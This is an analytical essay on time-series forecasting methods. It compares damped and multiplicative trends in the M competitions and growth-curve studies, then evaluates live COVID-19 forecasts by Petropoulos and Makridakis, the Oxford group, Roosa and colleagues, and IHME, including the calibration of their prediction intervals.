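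The closest test, in James Taylor's *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend*, used the 1,428 monthly series from M3. Gardner compared the results with those of two other methods.

| Months ahead | Damped additive | Damped multiplicative | Automatic ETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 12.3 |
| 12 | 13.9 | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| 18 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 18.9 |
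| All horizons | 14.6 | 14.4 | 14.5 |

The multiplicative trend did only slightly better overall and at the longest horizon. The test shows that a multiplicative trend can be safe when it is damped, but it does not support using one without damping. The monthly M3 series also had at least 48 observations, far more than an early epidemic series.

Castle and colleagues found more favourable evidence for multiplicative growth. They took logarithms of each series before applying Theta, so the method halved a percentage growth rate instead of a fixed yearly amount. This reduced the symmetric MAPE on the yearly M3 series from 16.7% to 16.0%. A simplified version, THIMA.log, scored 13.6% on the yearly M4 series, one percentage point lower than the original Theta.

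When one more year of M3 data was withheld, both logarithmic versions still beat Theta, though their ranking relative to each other reversed. Their forecasts are exponential and never level off, but they grow at half the estimated past rate, which makes them much more cautious than forecasts from ETS(M,M,N).

The M4 figure comes from a method that Castle and colleagues developed after the competition, when the outcomes were public. Their competition entry, which also used logarithms and reduced the growth rate, scored 13.9%. That score is stronger evidence because they submitted the entry before seeing the outcomes.

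The competitions show that forecasters should usually expect less growth than the recent past suggests. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, who left multiplicative trends out of their OTexts textbook, were therefore right to be wary of undamped ones, but the competitions don't show that percentage growth is a bad assumption in itself.

### Competitions between S-curves

The M competitions did not include logistic or Gompertz curves as separate methods. Researchers in technological forecasting ran their own comparisons, because sales of a new product often rise slowly, then quickly, then level off as most potential buyers come to own it.

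Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam compared 17 curves in *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), using 25 series on the spread of telephones in 15 countries. They fitted each curve to 20 years of data, forecast the next 10 or 11 years, and measured the errors by MAPE and root mean squared error. They also checked whether the calculation converged and whether the estimated ceiling was plausible.

The logistic, the Gompertz and a variant called the local logistic did best. They were significantly more accurate than more flexible curves such as the extended logistic and the flexible logistic, which is consistent with extra parameters being hard to estimate from a short series. The local logistic partly resembles exponential smoothing in that its forecast starts from the latest observation rather than from the fitted curve.

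Young (1993), in *Technological Growth-Curves*, fitted nine curves to many growth series that she had sorted by their characteristics. Her main result was a procedure for choosing a curve from the characteristics of the data before fitting, rather than one best curve. The procedure would be useful in an epidemic if the relevant characteristics were visible early.

In *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam sorted 29 models into three classes according to when the inflection point comes. In simulated data, a suitable class was easier to identify than the best model, so they combined forecasts from several models. Before the inflection point, however, even the class can be hard to identify.

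Meade, in *Applications of Diffusion Models in Telecommunications*, warns that forecasts made before the inflection point are highly uncertain and that the curve with the best fit doesn't always give the best forecast, using cable television in the United States as an example. He also describes two ways to add information that a single series lacks. One is to pool data from several countries, as researchers did for digital mobile phones. The other is to let the ceiling depend on outside conditions, as in a model of British business telephones. An epidemic forecaster could try either, but pooling requires data from earlier outbreaks elsewhere, and a ceiling that depends on a lockdown requires knowing what the lockdown will achieve.

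These contests compare S-curves only with each other, so they provide no evidence that an S-curve would beat a damped trend. The data also favoured S-curves, because researchers chose telephones and other technologies whose growth was expected to level off. Unlike an epidemic, the growth of a country's telephone network does not start a second wave when people change their behaviour. A later comparison, *Forecasting S-shaped diffusion processes via response modelling methodology*, again used published data that Meade and Islam had collected, 47 sets in all. Researchers have therefore tested many curves on a fairly narrow range of series.

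### Do the results carry over to epidemics?

Most competition series have little to do with disease. The International Institute of Forecasters lists the 645 yearly series in M3 as 245 demographic, 146 from individual firms and similar small units, 102 industrial, 83 macroeconomic, 58 financial and 11 others. M4 used the same six categories, none of which was for epidemics.

Defenders of ETS(M,M,N) can argue that the competition data are the wrong test for epidemic forecasting. Early cases grow by a percentage because each infected person infects others, and few business series grow this way. On this argument, a straight line would be the wrong model for case counts from the start, even if it forecasts factory output well.

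The reply is partly right, but percentage growth is common in the competition data. Castle and colleagues used a rule to decide whether to take logarithms of each series, and took them for about 97% of the yearly M4 series. They had deliberately biased the rule toward logarithms, but they also found that steady percentage growth with occasional large shocks described these series well.

The competitions lack fast-growing series. The simulated series that Castle and colleagues designed to match the yearly M4 data grow by about 3% a year on average. At that rate, an exponential forecast for six years ahead is only about 1% higher than a straight line, so their accuracy scores barely differ. At 20% growth per period, the exponential forecast is 36% higher after six periods.

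In the simulations, the advantage of working with percentages increased with the growth rate. When average growth was 1% a year, Theta had an error of 13.6% and THIMA.log 13.0%. At 5%, the errors were 22.4% and 16.6%. Early epidemics grow much faster than that, so a method that adds a fixed number of cases each day would probably forecast far too few cases while growth continued. This supports a multiplicative trend, but the simulated growth rates did not tend to decline over time, whereas those in an epidemic wave do.

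The ranking of methods can also reverse when all the series come from a single field. Robert Fildes collected 261 telecommunications series with little noise and very consistent downward trends. The robust trend method, which estimates a steady trend and is hardly affected by outliers, performed best on them. Gardner regards it as the only method that gives reasonable results for those series. Fildes, Hibon and colleagues (1998), in *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods*, confirmed that the series were more alike than those in M1, but found that the main conclusions of M1 still held, even though a different method was best.

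Epidemics may well be another such field, but this weakens the case for ETS(M,M,N) as much as the case against it. Competition results can justify choosing exponential smoothing for epidemics only if they apply to epidemics, and in that case they also favour damping the trend. ETS(M,M,N) itself was never entered in the competitions, so any support it gets from them rests on the good record of other exponential smoothing methods.

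A damped multiplicative trend seems to fit both sets of facts, since epidemic growth is multiplicative at first and then slows, but ten observations are rarely enough to determine how much damping to use. The next table shows how far off forecasts are when the damping is wrong, for two outbreaks that start from 1,000 cases growing by 20% a day. In one, growth continues at that rate for ten days, and in the other it slows exactly as a damped trend with φ = 0.9 predicts.

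| Forecast for ten days ahead | If growth continues (6,192 cases) | If growth slows (2,912 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative, 6,192 | exact | 113% too high |
| Damped multiplicative, 2,912 | exactly 3,280 cases, or 53%, too low | exact |
| Straight line, 3,000 | 52% too low | 3% too high |

If the two outbreaks are equally likely, the undamped trend has an average percentage error of 56% and the damped one 26%. The difference arises entirely because percentage error divides by the actual number of cases. Each method is wrong by 3,280 cases in the outbreak that doesn't suit it. A hospital that would rather have empty beds than too few could reasonably choose the undamped forecast. Petropoulos and Makridakis made the same choice, saying they preferred to forecast too many cases. The competitions didn't take such preferences into account. Their results also can't show how likely epidemic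 growth is to slow within ten days, because estimating that requires forecasts of real outbreaks.

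## Live forecasts that extended the current trend

During the first wave of COVID-19, two groups published forecasts that extended the current trend. Petropoulos and Makridakis forecast worldwide totals using exponential smoothing with an undamped multiplicative trend, or ETS(M,M,N). Castle and colleagues forecast individual countries using a more elaborate method that weakened the trend. Both groups' forecasts were accurate while growth was steady but poor when it changed.

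### Twelve rounds

Petropoulos and Makridakis used the worldwide cumulative totals that Johns Hopkins University compiled from 22 January 2020. On 31 January, they used the first ten totals to forecast the next ten days and posted the result on social media. They repeated this every ten days until late May, re-estimating the model with the ten new totals each time. The twelve forecasts cover 1 February to 30 May without overlapping.

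The table shows the forecasts for the last day of each of the first five periods.

| Round | Forecast for | Forecast | Actual | Error in total | Error in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 February | 209,000 | just under 43,000 | 388% too high | over 388% |
| 2 | 20 February | about 81,000 | about 75,000 | 7.7% too high | about 18% |
| 3 | 1 March | 83,000 | 88,000 | 6.2% too low | about 43% |
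| 4 | 11 March | 112,000 | almost 127,000 | 12.1% too low | about 40% |
| 5 | 21 March | 210,000 | about 305,000 | about 31% too low | about 53% |

The totals for round 2 follow from the published error of 5,800 cases, or 7.7%. The round 5 figure for actual cases is an estimate. Petropoulos and colleagues report that cases grew by a factor of 2.4 or more in three of the first eleven rounds. Those were almost certainly rounds 1, 5 and 6, which puts the round 5 total at about 305,000 or higher. It was below 413,000 because it fell inside the 50% prediction interval.

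Their journal paper describes how the later rounds went. All seven forecasts were too high.

| Round | Last day of period | Size of error in total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 31 March | under 10% |
| 7 and 8 | 10 and 20 April | 10% or more |
| 9 to 12 | 30 April to 30 May | under 3% |

The first forecast was almost five times the actual total. A daily growth factor that is 17% too high produces an error of that size in ten days. Petropoulos and Makridakis offer two explanations. The forecast ignored efforts to control the virus, including travel restrictions and two new hospitals in Wuhan, and the reported totals may have missed many cases. The hospitals can't have made much difference by 10 February, since they opened on 3 and 8 February and infections take time to appear as confirmed cases. Travel restrictions and missed cases are more plausible explanations. But ten totals also give a poor estimate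 of growth, so the forecast might have been far off even if nothing had changed in China.

In rounds 3 to 5 the forecasts were too low, because the virus was spreading in South Korea, Iran and Italy, and then the rest of Europe and the United States. This kind of growth can be hard to see in a worldwide total. If 80,000 cases are in a country where the outbreak has stopped, and another 8,000 are elsewhere and growing by 20% a day, the combined total at first grows by only 1.8% a day. Extending that rate gives about 105,000 cases in ten days, while forecasting the two groups separately gives about 130,000.

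In round 5, Petropoulos and Makridakis forecast cases separately for mainland China and the rest of the world. The two forecasts added up to 207,000 cases, almost the same as the 210,000 forecast from the combined series, so splitting the data wouldn't have prevented that miss. Splitting might have helped more in rounds 3 and 4, before the acceleration was obvious in the worldwide total.

The forecasts in rounds 7 and 8 were too high, as lockdowns around the world slowed the spread. The model performed best in round 6, when cases probably more than doubled in ten days and the forecast was less than 10% too high.

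### How accurate were the good rounds?

The percentage errors are small partly because the totals include cases that were already known when the forecasts were made. The round 11 forecast was for a rise of 24%, or about a million cases, so an error of just under 3% of the total could still be almost 18% of the new cases.

Round 2 also benefited from luck. The change in China's case definition on 13 February made its forecast look better, whereas Petropoulos and Makridakis say it was accurate despite the change. The forecast was 5,800 cases too high even after Hubei had added 13,332 clinically diagnosed cases overnight. Without those cases, it would have been about 19,000 too high, roughly the number of other cases reported in those ten days. This overstates the effect, because some of the clinically diagnosed patients would probably have tested positive later in the period anyway, but the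 7.7% error still makes the model look more accurate than it was.

The model was more accurate in rounds 3 to 5 than the simple assumption that each ten-day period would bring as many new cases as the one before. Forecasts based on that assumption would have been about 22% too high in round 3, 21% too low in round 4 and 46% too low in round 5. The errors from exponential smoothing were 6%, 12% and about 31%. A straight line through the latest few days would be a harder benchmark to beat, but Petropoulos and Makridakis don't report one.

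### Overriding the information criterion

In some rounds, Petropoulos and Makridakis used a multiplicative trend even though an additive one scored better on information criteria. They don't say which rounds or how large the difference was. One reason they give is that the multiplicative trend better reflected the nature of the data. This is a fair reason to overrule the criteria on a short series, since they don't account for how infections spread.

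The results only partly support the choice of a multiplicative trend. In rounds 3 to 5, the multiplicative forecast was too low, and a straight line with the same initial slope would have been lower. The other nine forecasts were too high, and a straight line might well have done better in rounds 1, 7 and 8, where the error was large.

Nine of twelve forecasts missing in the same direction is weak evidence of bias by itself. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least nine would miss in the same direction about 15% of the time. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that the forecasts weren't necessarily biased, because government actions changed the pattern in the data. They describe the forecasts as predictions of what would happen if nothing changed.

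That is useful to know, but it makes the model very hard to test, because forecasts that turn out too high are explained by successful policy and those that turn out too low by the virus reaching new places. Governments could also be expected to try to stop rapid growth. A method that ignores this will tend to forecast too many cases, which is a bias if the goal is to predict what will actually happen.

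### Is it safer to overestimate?

Petropoulos and Makridakis's other reason for keeping the multiplicative trend was that underestimating a pandemic does more harm than overestimating it. They wrote that "it is better to err to the positive direction". This seems obviously right if a shortage of hospital beds leads to deaths while a surplus wastes money.

The objection to raising the central forecast is that it mixes a forecast with a decision. A forecast should give the probability of each outcome, and its users can then allow for the harm of being wrong. Suppose failing to prepare for a patient does three times as much harm as preparing for one who never arrives. A hospital then minimizes the average harm by preparing for a number of patients that has a 75% chance of being enough. For worldwide cases in round 5, that number was 413,000. If a shortage does nineteen times as much harm as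 a surplus, the chance of having enough should be 95%, which raises the number to 1.19 million. The central forecast stays at 210,000 in both cases.

If the forecaster has already added a safety margin to the forecast, the hospital will add a second one without knowing it. Different users also need different margins. A government deciding whether to close businesses faces large costs if it overreacts, and Petropoulos and Makridakis describe SARS as an outbreak where exaggerated fears led to overspending and unnecessary restrictions.

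Petropoulos and colleagues connect the issue to a dispute over lockdowns. Cirillo and Taleb argued that the risks were so lopsided that governments didn't need precise information to justify them. John Ioannidis wanted better data to guide such costly decisions, and noted that the fatality rate among Americans with the disease could reasonably be anywhere between 0.05% and 1%. Both positions concern how to act under uncertainty, so even if Cirillo and Taleb are right, their argument is a reason to pay attention to the upper end of the prediction interval, not to move its centre.

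The preference for high forecasts is easier to defend as a tie-breaker when the data can't distinguish an additive trend from a multiplicative one. But publishing both forecasts would have shown readers how much the results depended on the choice of trend.

### Intervals that were too wide

The actual total was inside the 50% interval in eleven of the twelve rounds, when about six would be expected. If the intervals had been accurate and the rounds independent, the chance of eleven or more would have been about 0.3%. The exception was round 1, where the actual total was below the 50% interval but inside the 90% one.

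All twelve totals were inside the 90% intervals. This is weak evidence about the intervals' accuracy, because correct 90% intervals would contain all twelve outcomes 28% of the time. But the intervals' upper limits were very high.

| Round | Latest total | Total with a 5% chance of being exceeded | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | just under 43,000 | 1.2 million | about 75,000 |
| 3 | about 75,000 | about 600,000 | 88,000 |
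| 4 | 88,000 | 613,000 | almost 127,000 |
| 5 | almost 127,000 | 1.19 million | about 305,000 |
| 12 | 5 million | 15 million | about 6 million |

Petropoulos and colleagues concede that their intervals were not ideally calibrated, but consider wide intervals acceptable when an outcome is hard to predict. They defend the limit of 15 million by pointing to the three earlier rounds in which cases had grown by a factor of 2.4 or more. But cases grew much faster in those rounds than in May, when the total was rising by about 2% a day. It would have had to rise by almost 12% a day to triple in ten days.

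Petropoulos, Makridakis and Stylianou (2020), in the *IJF special section*, call the performance of their forecasts high, "with all predictions within the intervals". Any forecaster can achieve that by making the intervals wide enough. The width also undermines Petropoulos and Makridakis's proposal to treat large, persistent forecast errors as a sign that the epidemic had changed and might need a stronger response. If health officials had waited for a total outside the 50% interval, they would have been alerted only in round 1, when growth was slower than forecast, and not during the surge in March.

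Some of the uncertainty seems to have come from combining different outbreaks in one series. When Petropoulos and Makridakis forecast China and the rest of the world separately in round 5, the central forecast hardly changed but the uncertainty was considerably smaller. They thought this might be because cases outside China had only recently begun to rise sharply.

### What one live series can prove

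Because the case forecasts were live, Petropoulos and Makridakis couldn't quietly drop the first round or pick a model to suit the Chinese slowdown. They admit that the slowing trend in February suggested that COVID-19 "would not cause any serious problems", particularly outside mainland China. A later fit would hide this mistake, because someone who fits a curve to the finished series already knows what happened.

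Petropoulos and colleagues changed some details along the way, including the lower limit on the smoothing parameters. When they recalculated past forecasts, data revisions slightly altered some of them but never changed whether a forecast had been too high or too low. They report an average error of 7.6% for deaths five days ahead, compared with 9.4% for cases, but the evidence on deaths is weaker because more than half of the death forecasts were not live.

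The average error also depends heavily on when the exercise began. Round 1 alone adds 32 percentage points to the average ten-day error across the twelve rounds, and starting ten days later would have excluded it. Nobody observed the same epidemic without lockdowns, so it is impossible to tell from the series whether lockdowns caused the errors in April.

Worldwide totals are also easier to forecast than a single country's, because irregularities in different places partly cancel out. Petropoulos and colleagues expect their model to perform best on such combined data. The exercise ended while the total was still rising by about a million every ten days, so it never tested an undamped trend on an epidemic that had levelled off.

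### How the Oxford group extended a trend

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020) published forecasts for many countries almost daily from 20 March. They wanted a method that would recover quickly after a sudden change, such as a lockdown or a new way of counting cases. Many standard models pull their forecasts back towards past relationships, so they keep missing in the same direction once those relationships change. Their method would also miss at first, but its later forecasts would adapt.

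The method starts with the logarithm of cumulative cases or deaths and separates the trend from day-to-day noise. It divides the series into overlapping windows, fits a line in each, and allows for a change of slope on every date. A selection algorithm then keeps only the changes that matter. Averaging the results across windows gives a flexible trend. For COVID-19, Castle and colleagues applied this procedure to the daily changes in the logarithm, or to the changes in those changes, so that the trend could curve.

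A trend this flexible can produce wild forecasts, so the next step restrains it. Cardt, an improved version of their M4 competition entry, averages the forecasts of three simple time-series models. They run Cardt once on the trend and once on the trend's daily changes, which usually gives a steeper forecast, and then average the two results. They call this averaging "damping", but it isn't the same as the damping parameter φ in exponential smoothing.

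Because the averaging uses logarithms, a cautious forecast of 1,500 cases and a steep one of 3,000 combine to give about 2,120, slightly less than the ordinary average of 2,250.

They also published a second forecast, which averaged eight versions made by applying two ways of extracting the trend to data ending on each of the latest four days. A large gap between this average and the main forecast could mean that the trend had recently changed.

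### Oxford's early results

The first forecasts of confirmed cases, made on 17 March with data up to the day before, were remarkably accurate.

| Place | Total on 16 March | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 1,543 | 10,000 around 25 or 26 March | 9,529 on 25 March and 11,658 on 26 March |
| EU | almost 60,000 | 250,000 around 25 March | 252,770 on 26 March |
| US | 4,632 | 79,700 on 26 March | 83,836 on 26 March |

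The US forecast was only 5% too low, and almost all of the cases it predicted were new, so including the known cases barely reduced the percentage error. But it used the steep component alone, which Castle and colleagues describe as too strongly trending to use by itself. Like the first worldwide forecast in January, it extended very fast growth for ten days. The January forecast was wrong by 388%, and the US forecast was much closer largely because reported growth slowed in February but continued in the US in March.

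Death forecasts from the same day were less consistent. They were very accurate for Italy, far too high for the UK and far too low for the US. The UK and US had recorded few deaths by then, so those two forecasts were based on little data.

By 24 March, some case forecasts were becoming too high. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020), in *COVID-19 short-term forecasts Confirmed 2020-04-01*, noted that they had always expected this when growth began to slow. Their forecasts for China had already been too high because the method kept some upward trend after the outbreak there had largely ended.

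On 22 May, the group forecast a total of just under 272,000 UK cases by 30 May, and the reported total was 272,826, according to The Conversation's *Confirmed COVID-19 cases have now passed 10 million*. The error was about 0.3%, but most of those cases had been reported before the forecast.

### Smoothing and Oxford on US deaths

Petropoulos and colleagues compared the two methods using average percentage errors for cumulative deaths in the United States.

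| Days ahead | Exponential smoothing, 21 March to 30 April | Oxford, 24 March to 25 April |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 16.3% | 14.0% |

Exponential smoothing was slightly better one and two days ahead, and the Oxford method was better four days ahead. That pattern would make sense if weakening the trend matters more at longer horizons, as it did in the general forecasting competitions. But each smoothing average comes from only four forecasts, one per round, so one unusual day could reverse the ranking. The two methods' forecasts also cover slightly different dates.

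Another limitation of the comparison is that Petropoulos and colleagues produced their US forecasts afterwards, while the Oxford group published its own at the time. The results show that a simple smoothing model could come close to a much more complicated method, but they don't show which was better.

### Comparison with epidemiological models

Castle and colleagues also compared their forecasts with those of Imperial College London, which averaged three or four epidemiological models. The comparison covers deaths over the following week in 104 instances where both groups had forecast the same country and week. The percentages are of weekly deaths, not cumulative deaths.

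| Week ending | Forecasts | Imperial, average size of error | Oxford, average size of error | Imperial, average direction | Oxford, average direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 April | 29 | 75% | 41% | 69% too high | 26% too low |
| 11 April | 23 | 91% | 31% | 87% too high | 2% too high |
| 18 April | 24 | 35% | 30% | 31% too high | 12% too high |
| 25 April | 28 | 33% | 27% | 20% too high | 8% too high |

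The Oxford forecasts had smaller percentage errors than the Imperial forecasts in every period, but most of the advantage came before mid-April. In the last two weeks, as daily deaths began to fall in most countries, the two had almost the same average error in number of deaths. For the UK in the week ending 11 April, Imperial forecast 13,900 deaths and Oxford forecast 8,457. The actual number was 5,562.

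Imperial began publishing these forecasts on 8 April, so the outcomes for the earliest weeks were already known by then. Even without those weeks, Oxford's average error was lower, at about 29% compared with 51% for Imperial across the remaining 75 forecasts. The two groups used slightly different data, so Castle and colleagues scored each forecast against the data its group had used. Castle and colleagues were judging their own work and compared it with only one other group's combination of models.

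They concluded in their April 2020 draft that their forecasts outperformed several epidemiological models. The summary of Castle and colleagues' journal version claims only that the forecasts were better than some such models in the earlier stages of the pandemic. This narrower claim fits the table better. The Economics Observatory says that neither type of model is better in general, since each depends on different assumptions.

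Both groups' intervals were too narrow. Imperial's 95% intervals contained 65% of the outcomes, and Oxford's 80% intervals contained 60%. Castle and colleagues had originally published much wider intervals, but they judged these excessive and switched to using the narrower of two calculations at each end. Petropoulos and colleagues' 50% intervals were too wide, containing over 90% of the outcomes. Forecasters can therefore produce good central forecasts for a week or ten days and still badly overestimate or underestimate the uncertainty.

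Castle and colleagues also fitted a simple susceptible-infected-removed model to confirmed cases in the UK and compared its forecasts with their own for 20 March to 5 April. They found that the epidemic model gave very little guidance about short-term changes, although it might describe a completed epidemic well. The comparison covered one country while its cases were growing fastest, which favoured a method that extends the current trend.

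The forecasters acknowledged that their method couldn't reproduce the full S-shape over a long horizon. When growth slowed, they used a shorter stretch of data for part of the forecast and allowed for sudden steps in the growth rate. They also added separate scenario forecasts based on China's first wave, where about two thirds of confirmed cases came after the peak. For each country, they used a computer to select the mixture of four scenarios that best matched the data. They did this only once a slowdown had appeared, because they needed enough data to choose between the scenarios.

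## Live forecasts that assumed a ceiling

Some forecasters extended the current trend, while others fitted S-curves and published the totals at which they expected an outbreak to level off. Three such forecasts covered COVID-19 cases in China in February 2020, COVID-19 deaths in the United States that spring, and AIDS in the United States from 1988 onwards. Each included at least one total that was far too low, although the five-day forecasts for China were fairly good.

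### China in February 2020

In *Real-time forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic in China*, Roosa, Lee and colleagues (2020) fitted the generalised logistic, Richards and sub-epidemic models to cumulative cases, forecasting Hubei and the rest of China separately. Their data began on 22 January, so the first forecast, on 5 February, used 15 observations and the last, on 9 February, used 19.

On 9 February, Hubei had 27,100 cases and the other provinces had 10,189. The table shows the range of the three models' average forecasts from that day.

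| Forecast for | Hubei | Rest of China |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 34,509–34,596 | 11,317–12,118 |
| 19 February | 36,854–37,230 | 11,549–13,069 |
| 24 February | 37,415–38,028 | 11,588–13,499 |

Roosa and colleagues concluded that the epidemic had "reached saturation" in both areas. That conclusion was too strong even by their own forecasts, which showed Hubei's total rising by about 40% in 15 days.

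Hubei then started counting clinical diagnoses, and its total jumped to 48,206 on 13 February, well above the forecast for 24 February, and reached about 64,000 by 24 February. Roosa and colleagues warned that any assessment of their forecasts would have to allow for the new definition. Without the 13,332 clinical diagnoses added overnight, the total on 13 February would have been 34,874, slightly above the forecast for 14 February. If Hubei had reported another 1,508 laboratory-confirmed cases on 14 February, as it did on 13 February, the five-day forecast would have been about 5% too low for the total and 20% too low for new cases.

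The 15-day forecast was probably too low even under the old definition. It allowed for about 3,200 more cases after 13 February, or fewer than 290 a day. For the forecast to hold, new daily laboratory-confirmed cases would have had to fall by about four fifths almost immediately.

The forecasts for the rest of China did better. Official counts there reached about 12,900 by 24 February, an increase of about 2,700. The three models had forecast between 1,399 and 3,310 new cases, so the choice of curve still mattered a great deal.

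To calculate 95% prediction intervals, Roosa and colleagues refitted each model to 200 simulated datasets and ran 30 simulations from each fit. They assumed Poisson errors, under which a count of 2,000 typically varies by only about 45 cases. Real reported counts were much more erratic. They also fitted running totals because these looked more stable, but this makes forecasts seem more precise than they are. Hubei's intervals narrowed as each day's data arrived because the fitted curves agreed more closely, but the curves could still have been wrong.

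The sub-epidemic model usually had the widest intervals. On 5 February it also forecast far more cases in Hubei than the other two models did, possibly because 15 observations were too few to estimate its five parameters.

### Guangdong and Zhejiang

A follow-up, *Short-term Forecasts of the COVID-19 Epidemic in Guangdong and Zhejiang, China* (Roosa, Lee and colleagues, 2020), fitted new cases instead of running totals. It used 23 daily counts from each province, up to 13 February, and left out Hubei because its case definition had changed.

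| Province | Total on 13 February | Forecasts for 23 February | Upper limits of 95% intervals | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong | 1,241 | 1,306–1,322 | 1,410–1,748 | about 1,340 |
| Zhejiang | 1,145 | 1,189–1,499 | 1,286–2,020 | about 1,205 |

In Zhejiang, the generalised logistic and Richards curves correctly forecast that the outbreak was nearly over. The sub-epidemic model forecast 354 more cases, but only about 60 occurred. Roosa and colleagues had reasonably advised readers to pay most attention to the sub-epidemic model, because a change in the case definition might have caused the apparent slowdown.

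### Why a ceiling suited China but not the world

Forecasters had good reasons to expect the wave in China to end. The government locked down Wuhan on 23 January and nearby cities in the following days. Outside Hubei, growth was already much slower than exponential, with an estimated exponent p of 0.67. The forecasts assumed that the control measures would remain in place, and they did during those two weeks.

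The worldwide total also appeared to be levelling off. It was just under 43,000 on 10 February, about 75,000 on 20 February and 88,000 on 1 March. Putting these three totals into the formula from Prasse and colleagues gives a logistic curve with a ceiling of about 92,000. This curve would have forecast 91,000 cases for 11 March, 28% below the actual total of almost 127,000. The exponential smoothing forecast published at the time was 12% too low. By 21 March, the total was more than three times the ceiling.

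The new case definition makes the February totals an imperfect basis for this calculation. Even with a cleaner series, the main problem would have been that the curve mostly described the end of China's wave rather than the outbreaks just beginning elsewhere. A ceiling on the worldwide total made sense only if the virus did not spread widely in new places.

### IHME's bell curve for US deaths

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, began forecasting US deaths and hospital demand in late March 2020. Its model became influential at the White House. It fitted cumulative deaths per head, D(t), in each state with an S-curve based on the Gaussian error function:

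D(t) = (p/2)[1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here p is the final death rate, β is the date of the inflection point and α controls how steep the curve is. Daily deaths follow a symmetric bell curve proportional to exp(−α²(t − β)²), so cumulative deaths at the peak are half the final total, as with a logistic curve.

The bell curve has a much shorter tail than the logistic curve. After a logistic epidemic peaks, the daily rate of decline approaches a constant, r. In a bell curve, the growth rate of daily deaths is −2α²(t − β), so the rate of decline keeps rising. If deaths are falling by about 5% a day ten days after the peak, they fall by about 10% a day after twenty days and 15% after thirty.

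*The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports why IHME fitted a curve instead of using a standard epidemic model. The institute objected that models in which everyone mixes at random ignored changes in behaviour and predicted millions of US deaths. It also thought deaths were better recorded than cases while tests were scarce. In Wuhan, new infections had almost stopped when less than 0.5% of the population had a confirmed infection.

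Wuhan was the only place in IHME's data where deaths had levelled off, so the model relied on it to estimate what social distancing would achieve. Wuhan was good evidence that a wave can end long before most people are immune, but not that US deaths would fall as quickly as they had risen. IHME's first forecast, *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, assumed that states without full restrictions would adopt them within a week and keep them in place. A Johns Hopkins review warned that the method had limited ability to capture slow declines and resurgences.

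### From 60,000 deaths to 134,000

IHME first forecast 81,114 deaths over four months, with daily deaths peaking in the second week of April and dropping below ten by early June. It then revised the total repeatedly. Live Science's *Why a highly-cited coronavirus model now projects thousands fewer US deaths* reported a cut to about 60,400 by 9 April. IHME (2020) gave totals of 68,841 on 13 April and 60,308 on 17 April, and said that deaths might have peaked on 15 April. KFF Health News' *Popular Model Adjusts Forecast To 74K U.S. Deaths By August* (2020) reported a rise to more than 74,000 on 27 April, and the technology news site GeekWire reported a total of 72,860 the next day. On 4 May, IHME (2020) introduced a new model and raised the total to 134,475.

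| Forecast made | Projected US deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | 81,114 | 38,242–162,106 |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063–140,381 |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 |

The late March forecast covers the following four months, and the other two run to 4 August. *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* reports that the US passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April and 125,000 by 1 July. By 4 August the total was about 156,000. The forecast of 17 April was 61% below that, and the upper limit of its interval was also too low. The intervals published in late March and on 4 May both contained the actual total.

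IHME's forecast got the peak date roughly right, but its decline was far too fast. A single bell curve that peaks at 2,300 deaths a day and falls to ten a day fifty days later adds up to about 87,000 deaths, close to IHME's first forecast. Three weeks after the peak, that curve gives about 900 deaths a day. But the actual death toll rose from about 56,000 around 27 April to 72,050 on 5 May (the Cato Institute's figure), which is still about 2,000 deaths a day.

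The data available in April were not enough to determine how fast deaths would fall. *An ensemble n-sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic trajectories* describes several models fitted to US deaths up to 20 April. The two highest-ranked models fitted the data about equally well, but one forecast that deaths would decline over the next 30 days and the other that they would remain stable.

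### How often IHME's intervals contained the outcome

*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared IHME's 95% prediction intervals for daily deaths in each state with the reported numbers. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) did the same for New York State at horizons of up to 14 days. The table shows how often the intervals contained the reported number of deaths.

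| Version of the model | All states, one day ahead | New York, 1 to 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First version, late March to early April | 24–49% | 54% |
| Revised versions, April | 74–100% | 74% |
| Major revision, early May | 45% | 53% |

The improvement in April came mainly from wider intervals. Marchant and colleagues found no improvement in the central forecasts, and in New York the intervals were about 300 to 2,000 daily deaths wide. After the May revision, the intervals narrowed and their coverage worsened again.

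Many of the early misses may reflect irregular reporting. For 30 March, reported deaths were below the interval in 47% of locations and above it in 26%. The next day they were below it in 16% and above it in 51%. The epidemic itself would not change direction so abruptly across the country. IHME's original intervals allowed for uncertainty about the fitted curve, but apparently not for daily noise in reporting. This omission would also explain why coverage was often worse one day ahead than two or three days ahead.

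IHME presented its forecast ranges as 95% intervals for daily deaths, so reporting noise does not excuse their poor coverage, although it does complicate the scoring. Chin and colleagues found large differences between the death counts that forecasters used for New York. One source recorded a negative number of deaths on 19 April, after corrections to earlier data.

IHME's forecasts of intensive care use in New York for 1 April, made from 25 to 31 March, were far too high. None of their intervals contained the actual number of beds in use, even though they were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. From the third week of April, the central forecasts were too low, and in late April the model forecast that no intensive care beds would be needed by mid-May. IHME calculated bed use from its death forecasts and assumptions about admissions and lengths of stay, so that conversion may have caused some of these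 errors.

Other models were also inaccurate. Chin and colleagues compared IHME's model with those of three other groups and found that only 10.2% of the four models' forecasts of daily deaths were within 10% of the reported figure. None of the four was consistently the most accurate. The Los Alamos National Laboratory's intervals had the best coverage, but its forecasts began only on 16 April, after the most important early decisions.

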